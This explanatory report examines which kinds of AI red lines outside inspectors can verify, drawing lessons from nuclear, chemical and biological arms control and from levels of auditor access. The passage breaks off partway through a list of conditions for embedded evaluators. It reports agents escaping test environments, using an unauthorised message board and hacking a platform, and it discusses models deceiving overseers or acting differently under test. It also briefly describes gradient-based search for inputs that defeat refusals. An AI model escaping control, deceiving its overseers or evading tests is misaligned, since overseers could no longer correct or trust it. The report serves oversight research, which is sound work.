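# Which Kinds of AI Red Lines Can an Outside Inspector Verify?

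## What are AI red lines, and what does it mean to verify one?

An AI red line is a prohibition on an AI system, or on a way of developing one, that allows no exceptions. One example would be a ban on any model that helps novices build biological weapons. Scientists and campaign groups have pressed governments to agree on such prohibitions, mainly because they fear irreversible harms, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that its developers can no longer control. Most of the proposals also demand verification, which means that someone other than the developer gathers evidence and uses it to judge whether the developer has complied. This inspector might be a regulator, an independent evaluator, a treaty organisation or another state.

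A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called its weights, and a comparatively short program that runs them. During training, the developer feeds the model data, or gives it tasks and scores the results, and computers adjust the weights a little at each step to improve performance. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during this process. Internal deployment means that a company uses a model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, whether or not the public has access to it. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model and also train it further, so the version an inspector tested in March may differ from the one in use in April.

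### The proposals and where they stand

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior scientists from China and the West. The signatories proposed five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their designers and regulators. They said the list was not exhaustive and asked for methods to "operationalize" the lines before any model came close to crossing one.

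A broader campaign followed in September 2025, when two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN General Assembly. According to the launch press release, more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed; the campaign now lists over 300 and over 90. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no particular list and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They do regard earlier company promises as groundwork, including those that leading developers made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Those companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A company can cross such a threshold and carry on if it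 judges its safeguards good enough, whereas a red line in the strict sense allows no such exception.

Governments took up part of the demand a year later. On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In it, political leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation with "sufficient access to assess risks". They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They do not specify the thresholds or prohibit anything. The first version had 22 signatories, including three foreign ministers and two people from Finland. On 25 September, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language news report, put the coalition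 at 26 countries, not including the United States or China.

Campaigners thought this too vague. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with CeSIA and The Future Society on 24 September, welcomes the call by "more than 27 Heads of State and Government" and then asks for one specific limit, on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. The statement objects that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on RSI, and calls on governments to turn those private limits into a "common, independently verified threshold". It does not say where the threshold should lie. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to the leaders' call with a similar demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group. Brakel also urged states to invest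 in hardware verification, which is technology for checking how computing equipment is being used, so that a later deal could include both China and the United States. Earlier in September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for agreed international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.

Governments have not reached the agreement proposed in the Global Call, and its deadline is weeks away. American opposition is one large reason. In a speech to the General Assembly, President Trump dismissed any international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue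 must not "drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes that warning and also mentions a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents.

In November, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Then on 25 November, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. The draft concerns the UN's role in convening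 talks on non-military AI.

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had also outlined a more modest outcome for 2026, a General Assembly resolution or joint ministerial statement that would open the way to treaty negotiations. The September call comes nearest to this, though its signatories agreed only to explore an institution. Governments have thus made more progress on how to carry out checks than on deciding what to check.

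### Capability, propensity and process

What an inspector would have to look for depends on the words that follow "no AI system should".

A capability line forbids any model that can do a certain thing, even if the model is never run. The IDAIS scientists wrote a line of this kind for cyberattacks, under which no system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses.

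A propensity line is about what a model tends to do. The same scientists wrote that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A model that is able to seize money or computers still follows this rule if it never tries to.

A process line governs how people develop AI. One example is the headline demand of AI Safety Connect, "Limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely", although this limit is temporary and somebody would have to decide when it ends. To verify a process line, the inspector examines a company's conduct, and a model's test scores are at most a clue.

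The five Beijing lines sort as follows.

| IDAIS line | Deciding words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | "able to copy or improve itself" | Capability, with a process condition attached |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power" | Propensity |
| Weapons of mass destruction | "substantially increase the ability of actors" | Capability |
| Cyberattacks | "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" | Capability |
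| Deception | "able to consistently cause" designers or regulators "to misunderstand" | Capability as worded, propensity in purpose |

Whether a model crosses the weapons red line depends on uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the other resources they have. A model may have learned the relevant biology but refuse every dangerous request, so that it provides no uplift until someone bypasses the refusals or steals the weights. Two inspectors applying the same wording could therefore reach opposite verdicts if one tests the model with its safeguards on and the other tests it with them off.

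The wording of the deception red line doesn't fit the worry behind it, which is surely that a model would have a propensity to mislead its overseers and would in fact do so regularly. Read literally, the line rules out even an honest model that would be good at lying if it tried, and skill at misleading people is hard to separate from general skill with language and knowledge of how people think. A model that crossed this line would also make an inspector's evidence about the other four unreliable, because the misunderstanding the line forbids is about the model's "likelihood or capability" of crossing them.

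None of the five red lines is purely a process line, but the enforcement plan in the same document relies heavily on process. The scientists want governments to register "training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds", where compute means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They evidently expect regulators to monitor how developers build models as well as what the finished models can do.

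A small change in the wording of a rule on self-improvement can change what an inspector has to check. If the rule is "no AI system may be able to improve itself", the violation begins when a model acquires the skill, and the inspector has to test the model. If the rule is "no AI system may improve itself without approval", the skill is allowed, and a company breaks the rule when AI-run research goes ahead without sign-off from anyone with authority. The inspector then needs approval records, computer logs and interviews with staff. A company could break the first rule while keeping the second. The IDAIS sentence mixes the two, because it covers systems "able to" improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". A test might measure whether a model can improve itself without assistance, but no test of the model can reveal whether a person gave approval.

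The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* divides red lines differently, into those on AI "behaviors" and those on AI "uses". Its organisers explain behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which combines capability and propensity. An inspector needs to separate the two, even if a campaign may not, because showing that a model can do something is no evidence that it tends to. Lines on uses restrict what people may do with AI, such as giving it authority over nuclear launches or using it for mass surveillance. They are a fourth kind of red line, outside this comparison. Progress on them is also slow. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

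### From a rule to a verdict

Verification runs through five steps: rule, declaration, observation, inference and judgement. The cyberattack line can serve as an illustration.

1. **Rule.** Somebody has to turn "autonomously" and "serious financial losses" into terms that two inspectors would apply alike. They might decide that a model is over the line if it can take control of a simulated company network of a stated design, with no human help and within a stated budget. The simulated network is then a proxy, something observable that the rule uses in place of the thing it is really about.

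2. **Declaration.** The developer states what it has: which models and checkpoints exist, where each one is in use, what its own tests found. Arms-control treaties often begin in the same way. A declaration gives the inspector something definite to check, and a false one can count as an offence in itself.

3. **Observation.** The inspector runs tests, reads logs and talks to staff. With black-box access the inspector can only send the model queries and read its answers; white-box access extends to the weights and the model's internal workings.

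4. **Inference.** Suppose the model takes over three simulated networks out of twenty. The inspector must get from there to a claim about real companies with real defenders, and from the checkpoint on the test bench to the others that the developer holds.

5. **Judgement.** Someone decides whether the evidence is strong enough to call the developer a violator. That takes a standard of proof, and a choice about which side has to meet it.

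A dispute can start at any of these points. A developer might accept every observation but still deny the inference, arguing that the simulated networks were easier to break into than real ones. If the rule is vague, giving the inspector better access will not settle the dispute.

An inspector can miss a violation or raise a false alarm by accusing a developer who kept the rule. Suppose 4 of 100 models are over the line, and a test flags 90 percent of violators and 5 percent of the rest. On average it flags 3.6 violators and 4.8 compliant models, so more than half of the accusations are false, even though the test sounds accurate. A stricter standard of proof would reduce false alarms but miss more violators. Only better evidence reduces both errors. Which error to risk is a political choice. Red lines concern irreversible harms, which is a reason to tolerate some false alarms, but states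 and companies that are wrongly accused may stop cooperating, and the inspector would then see less.

Proving that a violation happened is also different from proving that none did. If a model takes over a network once in a properly run test, that can show it has the forbidden skill, but twenty failed attempts don't show that it lacks the skill, because a more determined tester might have succeeded. Ruling out a violation is even harder when the inspector can't examine every checkpoint. If one of a developer's twenty checkpoints is over the line and the inspector examines five at random, there is a 75% chance of missing it.

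The asymmetry between proving a violation and proving compliance differs with each kind of red line. For a process line, the log of one unapproved training run may be enough to prove a violation, while proving compliance requires knowing about every computer that could have hosted such a run. For a propensity line, even a violation is hard to prove, because a single lie does not show that a model deceives systematically.

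### Four tests for any red line

Four questions bring out where a proposed line is weak, and they apply to all three kinds.

1. **Is the forbidden thing observable?** A training run draws electricity and occupies machines for weeks. A tendency to deceive has no such physical trace, and the inspector can only infer it from conduct or from the model's internals.

2. **What access does the inspector need?** Queries from outside may be enough for one line, while another calls for the weights, company records or a desk in the building. A rule that depends on access no developer will grant cannot be checked in practice, however clear its wording.

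3. **Can a violator hide it?** The developer might leave a checkpoint off the declaration or move work to an undeclared site. The model is a second possible source of concealment, if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

4. **Would detection come in time?** Proof that arrives after the harm may support a punishment, but for an irreversible harm it does not do the job of a red line.

Timing is a particular problem for inspectors because harm can start before a model goes on sale. The Center on International Cooperation, citing a UN scientific panel's brief, reports that in July 2026 autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still testing the agents when this began. An inspector who examines only products on the market would not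 see an event like this, or a model that a company deploys only internally.

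## What has arms control shown about which prohibitions can be checked?

How well arms inspectors have done has depended largely on what they had to find. They can count missiles and weigh plutonium. It is harder to tell whether a factory is making a chemical for ink or for mustard gas, and harder still to tell why a laboratory is growing a particular microbe. The table lists cases roughly from easiest to hardest to verify.

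| Agreement | What there is to find | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed 1987 | Missiles of a banned range | Ended in 2019 |
| New START, signed 2010 | Long-range nuclear weapons above a ceiling | Expired in February 2026 |
| Safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nuclear material missing from civilian stocks | In force |
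| Chemical Weapons Convention, signed 1993 | Toxic chemicals meant for use as weapons | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, signed 1972 | Germs and toxins with no peaceful justification | In force, without inspectors |

### Counting missiles and warheads

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. Inspectors then spent 60 days in the summer of 1988 checking the lists. American teams alone carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group.

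The two sides went on to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. Each kept resident inspectors at the gate of one of the other side's missile plants and could also make a fixed number of short-notice visits each year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the quotas as 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the five after that.

The inspections stopped in 2001, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied it, and by then neither side had the right to send inspectors. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

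New START capped long-range nuclear weapons rather than banning them, allowing each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) explains that the two countries shared a database of the weapons' locations, numbers and technical characteristics, which inspectors checked on site. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifying number, so a missile with the wrong number would have been evidence of a false declaration, even without a count of the rest of the arsenal. The two countries also watched each other by satellite and exchanged telemetry, the data a missile radios back in flight, for up to five launches a year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* lists these measures alongside an annual quota of 18 inspections.

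Eighteen inspections could not cover everything, and New START's negotiators did not expect them to. Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Secretary in the talks, told senators that the inspections would also deter cheating, because each side knew the other could "uncover discrepancies between what is reported and what is actually happening". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* quotes this testimony.

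In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. The American government then found Russia in breach of the treaty's verification rules because, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes, Russia was openly refusing inspections and withholding data. The government was much less certain that Russia had broken the warhead limit. In its 2024 compliance report, it said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year, a judgement based on satellites and other intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. When a treaty makes inspection compulsory, refusing an inspection is a visible violation that the other side can act on, even if the forbidden weapons stay hidden.

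No successor is in sight. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Washington has opened no negotiations with Russia or China. The three countries' presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

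### How much detection is enough?

Secretary of State George Shultz testified about the INF Treaty in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." Harack, Trager and colleagues quote the remark in *Verification for International AI Governance*, their study of how states could check AI agreements. American officials aimed for what they called effective verification, meaning the ability to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator any benefit from it. By that standard, the possible Russian excess in 2024 was tolerable, because ten warheads over a ceiling of 1,550 would be less than one percent and would not change the outcome of a war.

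The standard for verification gets much stricter as the permitted number of weapons approaches zero. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a treaty limiting a technically advanced state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the limit is zero. Most AI red lines are limits of zero. If one model could help a novice start a pandemic, even a single missed violation could do serious harm, so an inspector would have to catch the first one.

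In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) likewise ask for "early and reliable warning signs", where "early" means before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. This standard is easier to apply to a slow activity, such as building a missile force, than to a model that a company could put to work within days of finishing it.

Early detection helps little if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF case gives this some support, since nearly five years passed between the public accusation and the notice of withdrawal. But the complaint is about political will, which better inspection would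 not fix.

### What a sample of sites can reveal

Suppose a treaty covers 100 declared sites, that 5 of them are in violation, and that inspectors choose 18 to visit at random. Since 82 sites go unvisited, the first violating site escapes with probability 82/100. If it does, the next escapes with probability 81/99, and so on, which gives the chance of missing all five:

(82 × 81 × 80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.36

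The inspectors therefore have about a 64% chance of visiting at least one violator. They would have to visit 45 sites to raise that chance to 95% in a single round. They could instead draw a fresh sample of the original size every year. If the same five sites stay in violation, the chance rises to about 87% after two years and 95% after three, which helps only if such a delay is acceptable under the treaty.

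An inspector who visits a violating site may also miss the violation. If the chance of spotting it is only 50%, the 64% falls to about 38%.

New START allowed American inspectors 18 visits a year for 35 Russian sites, while the earlier START I treaty allowed 28 visits for 70 sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. If one site had been in violation and inspectors had picked a different site at random for each visit, they would have had a 51% chance of reaching it within a year under New START and a 40% chance under START I. Inspectors can do better than random by using satellite images and odd entries in the database to choose sites.

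Inspectors cannot find a violation at a site the state never declared by sampling the declared sites, even if they visit all 100.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Iraq exploited exactly this weakness in the 1980s. The IAEA, which is based in Vienna, checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from reactors and fuel plants to make bombs. Its method resembles a financial audit. Each facility submits an itemised list of its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, form and location, and inspectors compare the list with their own measurements, as Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes. The basic sum is:

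material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines effective verification through goals for how large a diversion of nuclear material it should detect and how quickly. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor.

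At a large plant, measurement error can still exceed the amount of missing material that inspectors aim to detect. If a facility processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within one percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore adds seals and cameras, which can show that someone has moved material even when the measurements are too imprecise to reveal it.

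Iraq's declared material passed these checks. But Iraqi scientists were working to enrich uranium for a bomb at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre that the inspectors regularly visited. The agency uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, using powers that the UN Security Council had imposed on the defeated country. Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq also hid the extent of the programme from American intelligence before the war, and concealed parts of it for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

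The Additional Protocol of 1997, adopted in response, requires states that accept it to declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice and take swabs, which may pick up particles from enrichment work the state has tried to hide. The agency also checks states' declarations and inspectors' findings against outside information. Krawec describes an internal database that collects news, trade announcements and scientific papers twice a day.

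With these changes, the agency began checking whether a state's declaration was complete, as well as whether the declared material was all there. It can judge completeness with some confidence only where states cooperate. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought it into force. Inspectors can also lose access they have had for years. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and inspectors could no longer account for the highly enriched uranium they had been measuring there.

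### Chemicals with peaceful uses

Plutonium has few civilian uses and few places handle it, but many of the chemicals that go into weapons also go into pesticides, dyes and plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bases its ban on purpose. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The rule covers poisons not yet invented, so a government cannot escape it by altering a molecule.

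But an inspector cannot tell from a drum of chlorine what its owner intends to do with it. The convention therefore adds three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that have served as weapons or as ingredients for them. States declare the plants that make or use more than set amounts of these chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit those plants. In the terms used for AI rules, the lists are a proxy for hostile purpose.

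The system has worked well on stockpiles that states admitted to having. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of them, more than 72,000 tonnes. It worked less well against the use of chlorine in Syria. Chlorine is on none of the lists because cities use it to treat water. In 2023 the organisation's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. This was clearly a violation under the general purpose criterion, but the evidence came from the attack itself, too late to protect the victims.

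The convention provides challenge inspections for suspected hidden activity. Any member can demand a visit at short notice to any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host may shield sensitive equipment but may not refuse. No state has ever asked for one, so nobody knows how well the convention's strongest tool would work. The usual explanations are that the accuser would have to reveal intelligence sources, might provoke a counter-demand, and would clear the suspect if the inspectors found nothing.

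### A ban that rests on purpose alone

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines its prohibition by purpose. It bans agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". But it has no lists of agents, no binding declarations and no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped to launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention but could not prove it, and outsiders learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its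 existence in 1992. The programme had run for most of two decades, and no organisation had been in a position to rule on whether it broke the convention.

From 1995, negotiators tried to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention with a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. Harack and colleagues explain that because offensive and defensive research look so alike, effective inspectors would have had to collect information across the civilian biotechnology industry, including trade secrets.

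The convention's lack of an inspectorate has another explanation. Harack and colleagues also report that the great powers thought covert violations unlikely to threaten their security seriously, and that American and British officials considered germs less useful in war than chemicals. The convention's members lacked a workable way to verify the ban, but the strongest of them also had little reason to develop one, so the convention does not prove that such a ban can never be verified. Chemical weapons mattered more to these powers, and they did not agree to ban them until they had solved the verification problem, which took decades.

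### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state that is complying with an agreement may not welcome inspection, because an inspection that reveals enough to verify compliance may also reveal enough to help an enemy.

They set this out in a model with two states. One may arm in secret, and the other monitors it and can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in any round with probability λ. If an attempt has not yet succeeded, monitoring catches it with probability τ. A deal can deter secret cheating when

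δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

*S* is the value that the deal saves by avoiding conflict, *G* is what the cheat gains from successful arming compared with being punished, and δ, a little below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward that the cheat expects to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The faster a state can arm, the more closely the other side has to watch it, and the effect can be large. With invented values of 1 for *S*, 5 for *G*, 0.1 for *k* and close to 1 for δ, a λ of 0.1 means the deal holds as long as monitoring catches about 33% of attempts. If λ doubles to 0.2 and nothing else changes, monitoring has to catch about 88%.

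Inspections can also reveal too much. If inspectors learn where bases are, how weapons work or how few there are, the monitoring state may gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. States can agree to inspections only if some level of openness allows verification without creating this danger. Sometimes no such level exists, and two states cannot make a deal even though both would benefit from one.

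Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could watch. They failed to limit aircraft and armies because those limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how depleted its stocks were. The Cold War SALT I agreement did not need inspectors because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. In the INF talks, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty had narrower inspections, aided by a sensor at the factory gate that could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing the permitted missiles' design.

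In the 1990s, weapons inspectors in Iraq needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the country's weapons programmes. That office also protected his life. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the visits, even though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and in 2003 the United States went to war over weapons that did not exist.

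This was a false alarm of the most damaging kind, but Coe and Vaynman's model excludes mistaken accusations based on evidence, because its monitor may miss a violation but never detects one that didn't happen. The case also shows that a refusal proves little by itself. Russia's refusal under New START was a breach of the rules, but it did not show that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit.

Coe and Vaynman suggest one solution, a neutral inspector who learns everything but reports only whether the state has complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to keep the rest secret, which is hard to expect after the experience in Iraq. The danger of openness can also change. The Soviet leadership accepted INF inspections partly because it concluded that its generals were using secrecy more to hide their own incompetence than to protect military secrets. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that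 domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

### How much of this applies to AI?

AI most closely resembles weapons in the facilities it needs. According to Harack and colleagues, the largest models take tens of thousands of specialised chips to create, and the data centres that hold them are visible in satellite images. Because chips are physical and finite, inspectors can borrow some of the logic of nuclear accounting. The more of a country's chips they can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be. Secret chip production would make that inference unreliable, just as an undeclared enrichment plant does in nuclear accounting.

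The dual-use problem in arms control also applies to AI, and it makes verification harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma: states want to restrain costly military competition without restricting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. The dilemma is acute for data centres, because the same machines can serve a hospital or train a model for cyberattacks, and the building looks identical from above in both cases. Interwar diplomats faced the same problem with aircraft factories. However, private companies own most of the relevant sites, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less dangerous at facilities that are run by civilian firms and hold few military secrets. That advantage will shrink as armed forces and intelligence agencies move their work onto the same machines.

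The parallel with nuclear material fails for a finished model, because software can be copied. Stolen plutonium shows up in the accounts as a shortfall, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and the accounts unchanged. An inspector can verify that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it up, but watching someone delete one set of weights doesn't show whether other copies exist. Copies are also much easier to hide, since a storage device that holds a model fits in a pocket.

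Another difference is that a missile has the same range whoever is watching, while a language model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and possibly whether it recognises a test. An inspector who has seen a model behave well in one setting therefore can't assume it will do so in others. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements solely about intent from their study because nobody can verify such agreements without observable consequences. A model's tendency to deceive differs from a government's purpose in growing anthrax, but in both cases the conduct an inspector can see may have an innocent explanation.

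Krawec argues that the useful comparison between nuclear and AI oversight is between individual tools. Citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, she notes that critics often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable because the technology, the means of enforcement and the role of states are all different. She replies that these objections concern the institution as a whole. Of the 24 tools she reviews, she gives a high feasibility rating to a public database of news, company filings and chip shipments, modelled on the IAEA's own, and a medium one to voluntary reporting by developers. Hardware inventories, the counterpart of nuclear material lists, get a low rating because they need a central body with the power to demand them.

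The reply shows that some of the IAEA's methods do not depend on radioactive material, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about enforcement. Anyone could build the highest-rated tool now because it needs nobody's consent, but for the same reason it would contain only information that companies and governments had already revealed. The IAEA had to obtain more access because such information had not been enough to expose Iraq's secret nuclear program.

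Harack and colleagues acknowledge a stronger argument for doubt, which is that, on a pessimistic reading of history, governments have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. Governments gave up biological and chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, and nuclear arsenals remained enormous even under treaty limits. But Harack and colleagues also observe that new technologies have sometimes led governments to consider arrangements that had seemed unthinkable, and that new methods of checking missiles helped make the INF Treaty possible. This precedent is a good one for rules about chips and data centres, where engineers might devise something like the missile sensor at the factory gate. It is much weaker for rules about what a model tends to do, because the sensor worked only once both sides could specify exactly which missile it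 should detect.

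## What are outside inspectors allowed to see inside AI companies?

Outsiders who examine an AI company mostly work under a contract with that company, rather than under a treaty like those that set where missile inspectors could go and how often. The contract determines what they can see, how long they can stay and what they can publish. These terms improved a good deal in the second half of 2026, but less than the companies' leaders had promised.

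### From queries to a desk in the building

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) was the first paper to explain fully why an auditor needs to do more than query a model. It distinguished black-box, partial ("grey-box") and white-box access to the model, and also described "outside-the-box" access to what surrounds it, such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. Since then, some companies have begun to let outsiders question staff and work on their premises.

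| Access | What the inspector can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read answers | Direct proof of a skill or a bad act, if a query brings it out |
| Grey-box | Also see some intermediate results, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Clues to what the model nearly did |
| White-box | Examine the weights, trace internal activity, train the model further | A much stronger search for hidden skills and behaviour |
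| Data and records | Read training data, code, logs and internal test results | Evidence of how the company built and used the model |
| Staff and premises | Question employees and use internal tools | Leads to things nobody declared or wrote down |

Having the weights helps an inspector partly because it speeds up the search for inputs that defeat a model's refusals. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens, and any one of them might make the model drop its refusals. An inspector with the weights can calculate gradients, which estimate how much a small change to the input would shift the output. One calculation roughly scores all 2 million ways of replacing a single token in a string, and the inspector then tries the best few. Someone with only black-box access would need up to 2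 million queries to rank the same changes.

White-box access also lets inspectors train the model further. A small amount of training can often remove its refusals, so inspectors can see what the model would do for someone who stole the weights.

An inspector who can only query a model has to trust the developer about which model is answering. A company could put a filter in front of the model or send the inspector's questions to a weaker one. An inspector who can read the weights can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change. Comparing it with the hash of the model that customers use would reveal a substitution, but the inspector would also need access to the machines that serve customers.

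For several years, outside inspectors usually had black-box access with some additions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some assessors early checkpoints, models without safety mitigations, and direct access to the chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before its answer). In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had similar access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could query the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, read the raw chain of thought, and see OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

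An outsider with this package can learn a lot about what a model can do, but very little about what the company does with it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, made this case in September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every running copy of the model.

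The access an inspector needs depends on the red line. For a capability line, an inspector most needs the weights, or at least a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. For a propensity line, transcripts from real internal use matter more. For a process line, white-box access to a finished model adds little to what the inspector can learn from the company's records and staff.

### The pledges of September

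In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stationing outside auditors inside the leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed the idea, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that on 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". An evaluator who works inside a company with such access is called an embedded evaluator.

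Researchers quickly tried to pin down what the promise should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, has more than 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and are meaningfully independent. The company does not own them, has no other significant business with them and never makes payment depend on the findings.
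2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may ask for redactions only within a time limit and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
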